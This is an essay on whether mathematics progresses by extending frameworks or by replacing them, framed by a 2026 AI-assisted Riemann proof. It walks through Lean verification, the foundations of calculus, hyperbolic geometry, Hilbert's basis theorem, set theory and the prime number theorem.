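# Paradigm shifts and incremental progress in mathematics, and what it means that AI builds on existing frameworks

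## Extending a mathematical framework and replacing one

A mathematical field's framework consists of the definitions, accepted methods and standard questions that its mathematicians share. Most research extends the framework by adding theorems and techniques while keeping the old definitions, methods and questions in use. More rarely, mathematicians replace the framework and stop using its definitions, methods or questions, even if they still accept the old theorems. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, called the framework and exemplary results that guide a science a "paradigm", and the overthrow of one paradigm by another a "paradigm shift". Scholars disagree about whether mathematics has such shifts.

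In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that many people had expected to wait for new mathematics. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof in November after working on it with the company's model Claude. According to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador, who is not a mathematician, adds that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as anyone can yet tell. The people who checked the proof write in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they look forward to explanations of its "new ideas".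 These remarks can both be true, because new ideas often arise within existing frameworks, and a new connection between areas is a much smaller change than a new type of mathematics.

Whether a proof extends a framework or replaces one matters for guessing what comes next, but not for whether the theorem is true. If AI systems can only extend frameworks, problems that need new concepts will remain out of their reach, though there may be fewer such problems than people thought. The distinction also matters for where new concepts will come from. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the success of AI tools depends on theories that human mathematicians built and rebuilt over centuries, because the tools train on those theories. A system that only extends frameworks would use those theories without contributing new concepts.

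### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software. The program they use most is Lean, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean's shared mathematical library, Mathlib, dates from 2017 and holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, all of which can be cited in new proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate mathematics and some research topics. Mathlib is perhaps the closest thing mathematics has to a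 written inventory of its frameworks, although it leaves out the questions that people in a field think are worth asking.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every proof. A bug in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026. The remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

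A more ordinary danger is that the code proves something other than the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it could pass. The same post discusses 290 AI-written papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The danger was smaller for the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of it well before anyone had a proof.

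Even a perfect check of a proof does not explain why the theorem holds. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight they can share, so a text nobody understands is not a proof. That seems too strong. The theorem can be settled even if most of the work of understanding it lies ahead.

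The check also does not show how new the mathematics is. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, finds that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore leaves the foundations unchanged, but it may still introduce new concepts, because a Lean user can add a definition on any line, and mathematicians build nearly all new theories by adding definitions to the same axioms.

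### Solving problems and building theories

Problem solving means answering a question that somebody has already posed, while theory building means creating the concepts in which people pose questions. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers distinguishes mathematicians who solve problems to understand mathematics better from those who seek to understand mathematics to get better at solving problems. Most see some truth in both views and lean towards one, and Gowers does not suggest that anybody only solves problems or only builds theory. Michael Atiyah, by his own account, hardly ever began with a particular problem; he wandered about, talked to people and let questions emerge. Paul Erdős left behind an enormous number of problems and solutions and is much less known for theory.

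In theory building, the effort goes into the definitions rather than the proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) ranks a theorem he calls shockingly easy to prove as his second-best result. Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes a few pages, and the preliminaries are even easier. Judging that work by the difficulty of its proofs would miss what was good about it.

Both theory building and problem solving can extend a mathematical framework or replace one. Much theory building extends what a field already has, as when somebody defines a useful new class of objects and existing methods stay in use. And people who set out only to solve a problem sometimes change how a whole field works, as Erdős did.

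### Five degrees of novelty

An "extension" can be anything from a routine exercise to a method that occupies a field for decades, and a new framework need not displace the old one. This section therefore uses a finer scale, with examples from Gowers at the lower end.

1. A known method on a new problem. To find a very large family of subsets of {1, 2, …, n}, any two of which differ in at least n/3 elements, a combinatorialist today simply picks subsets at random.
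2. A recombination, which joins known methods from fields that nobody had connected on that problem. Vitali Milman used probability to prove a theorem in geometry, that every symmetric convex body of high enough dimension has an almost ellipsoidal cross-section.
3. A new method or definition inside a framework. Erdős found a lower bound for the Ramsey numbers by colouring a network at random instead of designing a clever colouring.
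4. A new framework that contains the old one. The complex numbers include the real numbers and all their arithmetic.
5. A replacement. After Bertrand Russell's paradox of 1901, mathematicians gave up their informal notion of a set and adopted explicit axioms.

Erdős's argument introduced a new way of proving that something exists while leaving the framework, its objects and the question unchanged. Take N points and join every pair with a line, either red or blue. The Ramsey number R(k) is the smallest N for which every such colouring contains k points whose joining lines all have the same colour. To show that R(k) is large, one needs a colouring of a large network that contains no such set. Erdős chose the colour of each line by tossing a fair coin. Any k points have k(k−1)/2 lines between them, so the chance that all those lines match is 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplying by the number of ways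 to choose k points from N gives the expected number of single-coloured sets. For N = 2^(k/2) this is at most 2^(1+k/2)/k!, which is less than 1 once k is 3 or more. An average below 1 means that at least one colouring has no such set, so R(k) ≥ 2^(k/2). The argument proves that this colouring exists without constructing it.

Gowers points out that the result is famous because it opened the way to probabilistic arguments throughout combinatorics, not because it was difficult, had applications or settled an old problem. Had nobody reused it, it would look like a neat trick. Milman's recombination also became a standard method, as the principle behind his proof, that a quantity depending evenly on many small variables almost always lies near its average, spread far beyond the geometry where he applied it.

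This makes recent results hard to classify. How novel they are depends partly on two later steps, each of which takes more than a few weeks. The first is digestion, in which mathematicians come to understand a proof and use its ideas. The second is what Tao calls canonicalization, in which they restate the result in its natural form and absorb it into the standard theory.

Some cases are hard to classify. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes how Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve a problem that Erdős posed in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Specialists had begun by translating the problem into probability theory. The model stayed with whole numbers, but in Tao's reading its solution implicitly linked numbers and probability. By the strict definition this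 is perhaps not a recombination, since people had already applied probability to the problem, but the link came from an unexpected direction and surprised the experts. Castelvecchi judged in May 2026 that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature, and that cases like this one were exceptions.

### A cubic equation that leaves the real numbers and comes back

An example from the sixteenth century separates what a problem is about from what its solution passes through. Take the equation x³ = 15x + 4. The number 4 solves it, since 64 = 60 + 4. Girolamo Cardano had published a general formula for equations of the form x³ = px + q:

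x = ∛(q/2 + √D) + ∛(q/2 − √D), where D = (q/2)² − (p/3)³.

Here p = 15 and q = 4, so D = 2² − 5³ = 4 − 125 = −121. The formula requires the square root of a negative number, and no real number has a negative square. According to *solving cubics*, Cardano was baffled.

Rafael Bombelli carried on regardless in 1572. He gave the square root of −1 a name, *più di meno* ("plus of minus"), and, as Math10's *The solution of cubic and quartic equations* recounts, wrote down rules for multiplying with it. In modern notation it is i, with i² = −1, and √−121 becomes 11i. The formula now reads

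x = ∛(2 + 11i) + ∛(2 − 11i).

The first cube root is 2 + i. Its square is 4 + 4i + i² = 3 + 4i, and multiplying by 2 + i again gives 6 + 3i + 8i + 4i² = 2 + 11i. Likewise, 2 − i is a cube root of 2 − 11i. When the two roots are added, the imaginary parts cancel, giving (2 + i) + (2 − i) = 4, the known answer.

Every number in the problem is real, and so is the answer. The other two solutions, −2 + √3 and −2 − √3, are also real. A reader who saw only the problem and its solutions would have no reason to suspect that the calculation used non-real numbers.

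Cardano's formula needed the larger number system, but this cubic can be solved without it. Somebody who guessed the root 4 could divide it out and solve the remaining quadratic, x² + 4x + 1 = 0, using only real numbers. A generation after Bombelli, François Viète found a trigonometric solution that also stays within the real numbers, x = 2√5 · cos(θ/3), where cos θ = 2/(5√5). Guessing does not always work, though. In the nineteenth century, algebraists proved that if a cubic with whole-number coefficients has three real solutions, none of them a whole number or a fraction, then no formula can express them using only arithmetic and the taking of roots without leaving the real numbers. The complex numbers were therefore necessary, but only for solutions restricted to those operations. Forecasts that a famous conjecture "needs new mathematics" call for the same caution, because they are based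 on the methods people can imagine, and somebody may find another.

### Whether the theorems survive and whether the methods do

People arguing about upheaval in mathematics often confuse whether the old theorems survive with whether people keep using the old methods and asking the old questions. Both were true when the real numbers were extended to the complex numbers. Real arithmetic works as before inside the larger system, and engineers and algebraists still use it every day.

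By contrast, when the foundations of mathematics changed after 1901, the theorems carried over much better than the ways of working. Russell had considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself if and only if it is not, so the informal notion of a set led to a contradiction. Hales describes two remedies. Ernst Zermelo's axioms forbid the construction of such sets, while Russell's theory of types makes the expression something like a grammatical error. Most mathematicians today take set theory as their foundation, while Lean uses a form of type theory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate each into the other, with some extra axioms on the set theory side, so a theorem in one foundation can become a theorem in the other. The basic definitions still differ, and a newcomer to Lean has to learn a new way of writing mathematics.

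Whether old theorems survive is a weak test of whether a new framework extends the old one, because almost every change in mathematics passes it. A statement that follows from its assumptions will still follow from them, whatever later generations find interesting. Theorems also often survive only because someone has reworded them. "No number has −121 as its square" was a valid theorem before Bombelli, but it is true today only if "number" is changed to "real number".

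## 1680s to 1931: calculus, geometry and algebra change their foundations

Mathematicians kept nearly all the theorems of calculus but replaced the original justifications for them. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed the subject independently in the later seventeenth century, and Leibniz published first, in 1684. Greek geometers had found tangents to particular curves, using a separate argument for each. Calculus provided one procedure for almost any curve or moving body, and mathematicians used it for well over a century before they could explain why it was valid.

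### Calculus: from infinitesimals to limits, and back

Suppose a body has travelled x² metres after x seconds. To find its speed at that moment, let the time increase by a small amount, which Newton wrote as o. The distance grows by

(x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o².

Dividing by the extra time o gives an average speed of 2x + o. Newton then let o vanish, leaving 2x. Leibniz's followers treated the increment as an infinitesimal, a quantity greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, and dropped it because it was too small to matter.

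In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* that the argument is inconsistent, because dividing by o requires that o not be zero and dropping o requires that it be zero. Setting o to zero before dividing does not help, since that leaves nothing to divide. Berkeley, who became a bishop that year, wrote that such reasoning "would not be allowed of in Divinity". He was writing against freethinkers who mocked the mysteries of religion but accepted those of calculus.

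Berkeley also caught Newton using something close to a trick. If the sides A and B of a rectangle grow by a and b, the area grows by aB + bA + ab, but Newton wanted only aB + bA. He therefore measured the change from half an increment below to half an increment above, (A + a/2)(B + b/2) − (A − a/2)(B − b/2), so that the ab terms cancel. Berkeley thought it was much easier to see why Newton chose this method than what justified it.

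Berkeley accepted the results of calculus but thought the reasoning behind them was bad, and he explained the true answers by arguing that two errors cancel. For example, the tangent to the curve y = x² at x = 1 crosses the horizontal axis 0.5 units to the left of x = 1. A line through the point of contact and a second point on the curve, whose x-coordinate is larger by v, crosses the axis x²/(2x + v) units to the left, which is about 0.476 when v = 0.1. Treating this line as the tangent makes the answer about 0.024 too small, and deleting v from the formula then adds the same amount back. Berkeley checked the cancellation in a similar example against a theorem of Apollonius, who wrote in about 200 BC. His arithmetic is right, but it does not explain why the errors always match. They match because x²/(2x + v) gets as close as one likes to x/2 when v is small enough, a property that nineteenth-century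 mathematicians used to define a limit.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the 1820s and Karl Weierstrass some decades later rebuilt calculus on limits. In Weierstrass's version, the derivative of a function f at x is the number L such that, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ for which (f(x + h) − f(x))/h differs from L by less than ε whenever h is nonzero and lies between −δ and δ. For x², the quotient is 2x + h, which differs from 2x by the size of h, so choosing δ = ε is enough. The derivative is 2x, as before, but the argument never sets h to zero or discards it.

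The rules for calculating survived this change, but a few supposed theorems turned out to be false. Cauchy stated in 1821 that a convergent infinite sum of continuous functions is continuous. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel gave a counterexample, the sum sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …, in which every term is smooth but the total jumps at x = π. Cauchy's conclusion does hold under a stronger condition, uniform convergence, which requires the sum to approach its total at the same rate everywhere. The difference between ordinary and uniform convergence is hard to state without an exact definition of a limit.

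Mathematicians also gave up infinitesimals and proofs that appealed to motion or pictures. The Mathematical Association of America credits Berkeley's attack with helping to prompt work on foundations by Colin Maclaurin and the Bernoullis. But most of the work came much later, and Klein (1926), in *Vorlesungen über die Entwicklung der Mathematik im 19. Jahrhundert*, writes that the eighteenth century was so rich in discoveries that the feeling for rigour had receded. Weyl, in *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work*, recalls that most analysts of the generation before Hilbert felt the renewed demands for rigour as "a heavy yoke". According to *Klein vs Mehrtens* (2018), Felix Klein and David Hilbert were allies in trying to widen mathematics beyond the Berlin school's arithmetical style of analysis.

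In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson brought infinitesimals back. He took every true statement about the real numbers that can be expressed in a suitable formal language, and added a new symbol ε with the requirements ε > 0, ε < 1/2, ε < 1/3 and so on. For any finite set of these requirements, some ordinary fraction satisfies them all. The compactness theorem of logic then implies that there is a number system in which ε satisfies all the requirements at once. This system contains the real numbers along with infinitesimals, and the usual rules of arithmetic still hold. In it, the quotient for x² is 2x + ε, and the derivative is defined as the one real number infinitely close to that, which is 2x. This answers Berkeley's objection, because ε is never zero and the last step only rounds to the nearest real number.

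Robinson's answer depended on logic from the 1930s, so nobody in Leibniz's time could have given it. Most courses still teach limits, which can be used to prove the same theorems about real numbers. But the episode shows that mathematicians can drop a method because they can't justify it, then find a justification much later.

### Geometry: Beltrami's model of a second geometry

Euclid's fifth postulate, in its usual modern form, is that through any point outside a line there runs exactly one line that never meets it. It seemed less obvious than his other postulates, partly because nobody can follow two lines forever to see whether they meet. For about two thousand years geometers tried to derive it from the others. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that it was false, hoping to reach a contradiction. He derived many strange results and finally rejected them as repugnant to the nature of a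 straight line, although that did not make them contradictory.

Nikolai Lobachevsky in 1829 and János Bolyai in 1832 accepted results of this kind as theorems of a new geometry. In their geometry, infinitely many lines through a point outside a given line never meet that line. The angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the triangle's area, so two triangles with the same angles must have the same size. Neither could prove that the new geometry was free of contradictions.

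In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami found a way to read the new geometry as a part of the old one. Draw a circle on an ordinary sheet of paper and reinterpret the vocabulary:

- a "point" is a point inside the circle;
- a "line" is a chord, without its two endpoints;
- the "distance" between P and Q, on a chord that runs from A through P and Q to B, is ½ ln((AQ × PB)/(AP × QB)), where AQ and the rest are ordinary lengths.

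The distance grows without limit as Q approaches B, so these short chords are infinitely long by the new measure. Angles need a similar redefinition. Exactly one chord passes through any two points, as Euclid requires. But if a point P is not on a given chord, many chords through P never meet that chord. Some would meet it if extended beyond the circle, but the model has no points there. The fifth postulate therefore fails, although Euclid's other postulates hold.

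If somebody derived a contradiction from the axioms of the new geometry, we could translate the derivation word by word. Each axiom would become a theorem of Euclidean geometry about chords in a circle, and each logical step would remain valid, so the result would be a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. Therefore, if Euclid's geometry is consistent, Lobachevsky's is too. The same translation shows that nobody can derive the fifth postulate from the others, because such a derivation would also apply to the chords, where the postulate is false. Beltrami mainly wanted a familiar surface on which Lobachevsky's theorems held, and later writers put the argument in this logical form.

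All of Euclid's theorems still follow from his postulates. The first 28 propositions of his *Elements*, which he proved without the fifth postulate, hold in both Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry. But the statement that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° had been regarded as a fact about space, and now it applied only to Euclidean triangles. Geometers stopped trying to prove the fifth postulate and gradually gave up the belief that axioms describe the one possible space.

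Not everyone accepted this view of axioms. In 1899 Hilbert showed how to reduce the consistency of geometry to that of arithmetic by interpreting a point as a pair of numbers, a line as an equation, and so on. Beltrami had used the same kind of argument with a different translation. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) recounts, Gottlob Frege replied that axioms express thoughts about a definite subject matter, and that consistency alone cannot show that the objects exist. Hilbert took consistency as grounds for accepting a theory. Most mathematicians have sided with Hilbert in practice, but his approach made the consistency of arithmetic an urgent question, since there was nothing more basic to translate arithmetic into.

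### Invariant theory: Gordan's lists and Hilbert's existence proof

Hilbert had made his name a decade earlier in the theory of invariants. Take the expression ax² + bxy + cy². If x is replaced by x + ty, for any number t, the coefficients change to a, b + 2at and c + bt + at². The quantity b² − 4ac stays the same, because the extra terms cancel:

(b + 2at)² − 4a(c + bt + at²) = b² − 4ac.

It is an invariant. Expressions of higher degree or with more variables have many invariants, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a finite number of them always generate the rest by addition and multiplication.

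Arthur Cayley asserted in 1856 that no finite list exists for expressions in two variables of degree five. According to *The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016), Paul Gordan corrected him in 1868 by proving that a finite list exists for expressions in two variables of every degree. Gordan's proof also gave a method for computing the list. It covers covariants as well, which are related expressions that may contain x and y in addition to the coefficients. *Algebraic invariants* reports that the method gave 23 forms for degree five and 26 for degree six. Reid, in *Constance Reid on Paul Gordan*, mentions that a piece of Gordan's work might contain nothing but formulas for 20 pages. He tried for 20 years to extend the proof to three or more variables but could not.

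In 1888 Hilbert settled the question for any number of variables, with hardly any computation. His main tool is now known as the basis theorem. Given any collection of polynomials, however large, one can pick finitely many of them, F₁, …, F_h, so that every F in the collection has the form

F = Q₁F₁ + … + Q_hF_h,

where the Qs are also polynomials. Weyl describes how Hilbert proved it by adding one variable at a time, and guesses that Hilbert first wanted the result for a narrower purpose, to describe the relations among invariants, and then noticed that the proof worked for any set of polynomials at all.

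Gordan later found a simpler proof. It begins with lists of products of powers, such as x³y², in which no product divides another. If x³y² is on the list, any other product on it must have a power of x below 3 or a power of y below 2. That leaves five cases (x to the power 0, 1 or 2, and y to the power 0 or 1). Each case allows at most one product, because if two products have the same power of x, or the same power of y, one divides the other. The list therefore has at most six products. Repeating this reasoning for each further variable shows that every such list is finite.

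Gordan, in *Invariants of Binary Forms*, then arranges the terms of each polynomial in a fixed order and looks only at the first term. He considers all the polynomials that can be built from the collection by adding its members and multiplying them by other polynomials. Only finitely many of their first terms are not multiples of another first term, and he chooses one polynomial for each of these. The first term of any other polynomial is a multiple of one of the chosen first terms, so subtracting a suitable multiple of that chosen polynomial removes it. This leaves a simpler polynomial, and repeating the step finitely many times leaves nothing.

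Applied to the collection of all invariants, the theorem shows that every invariant is a combination c₁I₁ + … + c_hI_h of a fixed finite set of invariants. The multipliers c need not be invariants, but a further calculation replaces them with invariants of lower degree. These can be broken down in the same way until only the Is are left, so a finite list exists. But writing it down requires knowing which first terms occur among the invariants, and the proof gives no way to find out and no degree at which to stop looking.

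Gordan is famously supposed to have said of Hilbert's proof, "This is not mathematics, this is theology." The evidence that he said it is fairly good but late. Corfield (2007), in *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2*, reports that the earliest source found by the historian Colin McLarty is Max Noether's 1914 obituary of Gordan, published some 26 years after the proof. McLarty believes that Gordan did say it. Klein, who knew both men, writes that Gordan was dismissive at first and later allowed that theology too had its merits. *A Reverse Mathematical Analysis of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Basis Theorem* (2024) describes the remark as "reliably reported", which is perhaps a little strong. Other stories about Gordan have changed in the retelling. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota claimed that Hilbert, on Gordan's death, exclaimed that Gordan was an "Algorithmiker", but the word came from Noether's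 obituary.

The tone of the remark is less certain than its wording, but one contemporary, Gerhard Kowalewski, took it as a compliment. Gordan's actions are clearer, and they do not fit the usual story of an old man resisting the new algebra. Hilbert wrote in 1888 that he had found his proof with Gordan's "stimulating help". When Hilbert submitted the paper to the journal *Mathematische Annalen*, Gordan did think it was not ready, and wanted a clearer argument and a fuller development of the idea. Klein nevertheless considers the published proof simple and logically compelling.

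Hilbert supplied much of what Gordan had asked for. His second proof, published in 1893, starts from a few invariants chosen so that whenever they are all zero, every other invariant is zero too. He showed that each remaining invariant is the root of an equation whose coefficients come from these few. To do so he proved the Nullstellensatz, a theorem about the common zeros of polynomials that became basic to algebraic geometry. *We must know -- We shall know* (2020) treats the result as a full constructive proof, while *About Gordan's algorithm for binary forms* (2014) describes it more cautiously as "claimed to be more constructive". The caution seems right, since a workable calculation also needs a bound on the degrees of the generating invariants. With such a bound, mathematicians can list all invariants up to that degree by solving linear equations and discard those that the others generate.

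Gordan's theorem and his lists remained correct, but fewer people wanted such lists. Emmy Noether, Max's daughter, wrote her dissertation under Gordan and included 331 explicitly calculated invariants. She later led the abstract algebra of the 1920s, which studies whole classes of systems through properties such as the one in Hilbert's theorem. Algebraists now call systems with that property Noetherian. Weyl credits the theorem with helping to start this approach. Computation later became important again, and Michael Abramson, who translated Gordan's simpler proof, identifies in it the earliest known non-trivial example of a Gröbner basis, the standard tool computer programs now use to solve systems of polynomial equations.

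### Set theory: Cantor's infinities and the search for a safe foundation

The dispute over existence proofs was sharper in set theory, which Georg Cantor founded in the 1870s. Cantor counted two sets as equal in size if their members can be paired off, even when both are infinite. He proved that the real numbers cannot be paired off with the whole numbers. Given any numbered list of infinite decimals, one can form a new decimal whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth entry and is never 0 or 9. The new number differs from every entry, so the list is incomplete. Leopold Kronecker, who insisted that existence proofs construct their objects from whole numbers, opposed Cantor's ideas, while Hilbert was an early champion of them.

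Cantor's theory and Frege's logic both relied on the idea that any condition picks out a set, namely the set of things that satisfy it. The condition "is not a member of itself" then leads to Russell's paradox in two lines, with ∈ for "is a member of" and ∉ for its negation:

Let R = {x : x ∉ x}, so that for every x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x. Substituting R for x gives R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.

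Zermelo's axioms of 1908 block the first step of Russell's paradox. They allow a condition to pick out members only from an existing set A. Russell's set becomes R = {x ∈ A : x ∉ x}, and R ∈ R now holds if and only if R ∈ A and R ∉ R. This implies that R is not a member of A, which is not a contradiction. Since A can be any set, no set contains everything. Ordinary analysis never needed a set of everything, so its theorems carried over to the new axioms.

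Zermelo and Hilbert were not satisfied with avoiding the known paradox. Both considered a proof of consistency essential, as Glasman (2026) emphasises in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*. Hilbert had already asked for one in a lecture in Paris in 1900, where he also maintained that every well-posed mathematical question can be answered in finitely many logical steps. The translations that had worked for geometry were no use for arithmetic, so he proposed a different kind of proof. Under the plan of 1921, as Zach describes it in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, mathematicians would first put classical mathematics into axiomatic systems and then prove those systems consistent using only "finitary" reasoning, meaning elementary arguments about finite strings of symbols, which even a critic of infinite sets could accept.

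The leading critic was L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematics is a creation of the mind and that its objects exist only through construction. Unusually, his alternative would have required mathematicians to give up accepted theorems. His real numbers include choice sequences, which are sequences of ever closer approximations chosen freely one after another. Calculating a function of such a number can use only the approximations chosen so far. It follows, in Brouwer's mathematics, that every function defined on a whole interval is continuous. In classical mathematics, the function that is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ onwards is a counterexample. Brouwer would deny that this function is defined everywhere, since the approximations may keep closing in on ½ and we may never be able to tell whether the number is below it.

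Brouwer observed in 1927 that Hilbert's side still had no consistency proof and so, by its own standards, had secured nothing. The quarrel had also become political, and in 1928 Hilbert had his opponents removed from the board of *Mathematische Annalen* after they tried to organise a boycott of that year's international congress in Bologna. By then he believed that a consistency proof for arithmetic was nearly complete. In September 1930 he told an audience in Königsberg, "We must know. We shall know." The day before, also in Königsberg, Kurt Gödel had announced the first of two theorems that ended Hilbert's programme in its original form.

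Gödel's theorems apply to any consistent axiomatic system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turned statements about provability into statements about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If G had a proof, the system could also prove that this proof exists, which would amount to proving the negation of G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true. This argument is the core of the first theorem, which refuted Hilbert's belief that a single system could settle every question in its own language.

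The second theorem comes from writing out that argument inside the system itself, which gives a proof that if the system is consistent, then G holds. If the system could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot. So the system cannot prove its own consistency. Hilbert had hoped to prove consistency with finitary reasoning, which is apparently only a small part of what the system contains. If so, finitary reasoning cannot prove it either.

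Mathematicians kept set theory anyway. Glasman notes that textbooks now credit Zermelo's axioms, in their later form, with saving the subject from contradiction, whereas Hilbert had aimed to prove that no further contradictions were possible. Dirk van Dalen, Brouwer's biographer, concludes that Hilbert won the conflict socially but lost it scientifically. Glasman doubts that one can separate the two, since the social victory helped set theory survive the scientific defeat. That is probably part of the explanation, but mathematicians also had a practical reason to keep set theory. Brouwer's restrictions would have forced them to give up many familiar theorems, and in more than a century nobody has found a contradiction in Zermelo's system.

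### Where the four cases fall on the scale of novelty

Historians disagree about whether any of these changes was a revolution, but each fits fairly clearly into one of the five degrees of novelty. The calculus of Newton and Leibniz was a new framework that contained the old one (degree 4), since the Greek results on tangents and areas became special cases of it. The move to limits replaced definitions and proofs (degree 5) but kept the rules for calculating. Robinson's number system is also degree 4, because it contains the real numbers.

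Lobachevsky's geometry is an alternative to Euclid's and does not contain it. Bernhard Riemann's theory of curved spaces, which he presented in 1854, contains both as special cases, so it belongs at degree 4. In geometry, mathematicians replaced a standard question, how to prove the fifth postulate, and the accepted idea of what an axiom is.

Hilbert's work on invariants moved along the scale over time. In 1888 it was degree 3, a new method for a problem that Gordan had already posed. By the 1920s leading algebraists were using different concepts and asking different questions, so the work had led to a replacement in that field. An observer in the proof's first year could have seen that it was powerful and unusual, but not that it would make Gordan's kind of list unfashionable.

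In set theory, Cantor's infinite sizes extended ordinary counting (degree 4), and the move to Zermelo's axioms was a replacement (degree 5). Gödel's theorems are an odd case because his coding of proofs as numbers was a new method within the framework of axiomatic systems (degree 3) and changed none of Zermelo's axioms, yet it forced logicians to give up Hilbert's central question as he had asked it. They asked instead what stronger assumptions a consistency proof would need.

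## 1896 to 1995: famous problems solved with new theory and without it

When a problem resists good mathematicians for decades, many of them conclude that it needs a new framework. They have been right about only some of these problems. Mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem with a powerful theory and later proved it without that theory. The Riemann hypothesis for curves first seemed to require new foundations for geometry, but mathematicians later found a short proof. Nobody has yet found a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

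### The prime number theorem and Hardy's forecast

The number of primes below a large number x is close to x/ln x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 72,382. According to the prime number theorem, the ratio of the two tends to 1 as x grows.

Pafnuty Chebyshev came close to proving the prime number theorem in 1852. He showed that the ratio of the number of primes up to x to x/log x stays between about 0.92 and 1.11 for large x, by working out which powers of primes divide factorials. According to Goldfeld's *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, James Joseph Sylvester narrowed the range to 0.956 to 1.045 in 1892. Sylvester thought a proof would probably have to wait for someone as far above Chebyshev as Chebyshev was above ordinary people.

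Four years later, in 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem with complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. They used the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which Riemann had extended to complex values of s. The function is connected to the primes because it also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p.

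The crucial step is to show that ζ(1 + it) is not zero for any real number t. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains Hadamard's idea for proving this. For each prime p, the complex number p^(−it) lies on the circle of radius 1 around zero. If ζ(1 + it) were zero, these numbers would tend to cluster at −1, so their squares, p^(−2it), would cluster at 1. The zeta function would then be infinite at 1 + 2it, but it is infinite only at 1.

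In a lecture in Copenhagen in 1921, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asked whether anyone would find an elementary proof, meaning one without complex analysis, however difficult. He thought it "extraordinarily unlikely", because the theorem is roughly equivalent to the fact about zeros. Hardy (1922) added that such a proof would show that the parts of the subject are not connected as people had supposed, and that it was time "for the books to be cast aside" and the theory rewritten. He admitted that ruling out a method of proof is rash.

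Atle Selberg found the starting point for an elementary proof in March 1948. Let ϑ(x) be the sum of ln p over all primes p up to x, and let r(x) = ϑ(x)/x. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that r(x) tends to 1. Selberg proved that, for large x,

r(x) + (a weighted average of r(x/p) over the primes p ≤ x) ≈ 2.

Here the prime p has weight ln p/(p ln x), and the weights add up to about 1. Let A be the highest value that r(x) keeps approaching as x grows, and a the lowest. If r(x) is close to A, the average must be close to 2 − A. An average of values of r cannot be much below a, so A + a ≤ 2. The same argument for an x where r(x) is close to a gives A + a ≥ 2. Therefore A + a = 2, and the only remaining step is to show that A and a are equal.

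Selberg had got this far by April. In July Erdős heard about the formula and used it to prove that, for any fixed δ > 0, the interval from x to (1 + δ)x contains at least c·x/ln x primes once x is large, where c is a positive number that depends only on δ. Within two days Selberg had used this to finish the proof. Suppose r(x) is close to A. The average of r(x/p) is then close to a, its lowest possible value, so r(x/p) is close to a for most primes p. Choose one such prime, q. Since r(x/q) is close to a, the same reasoning shows that r(x/(qp)) is close to A for most primes p. Erdős's result guarantees so many primes that some point u where r is close to A lies just below a point v where r is close to a, with v ≤ (1 + δ)u. But ϑ never decreases, so

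Au ≈ ϑ(u) ≤ ϑ(v) ≈ av ≤ a(1 + δ)u.

Since δ can be as small as we like, A cannot exceed a, and both must equal 1.

Selberg had tried to discourage Erdős by telling him that the formula was probably too weak. He knew of a function that satisfied a similar equation without settling into steady growth, but he did not mention that this function sometimes decreased, which ϑ cannot do. They later quarrelled over whether to write a joint paper, and published separately in 1949.

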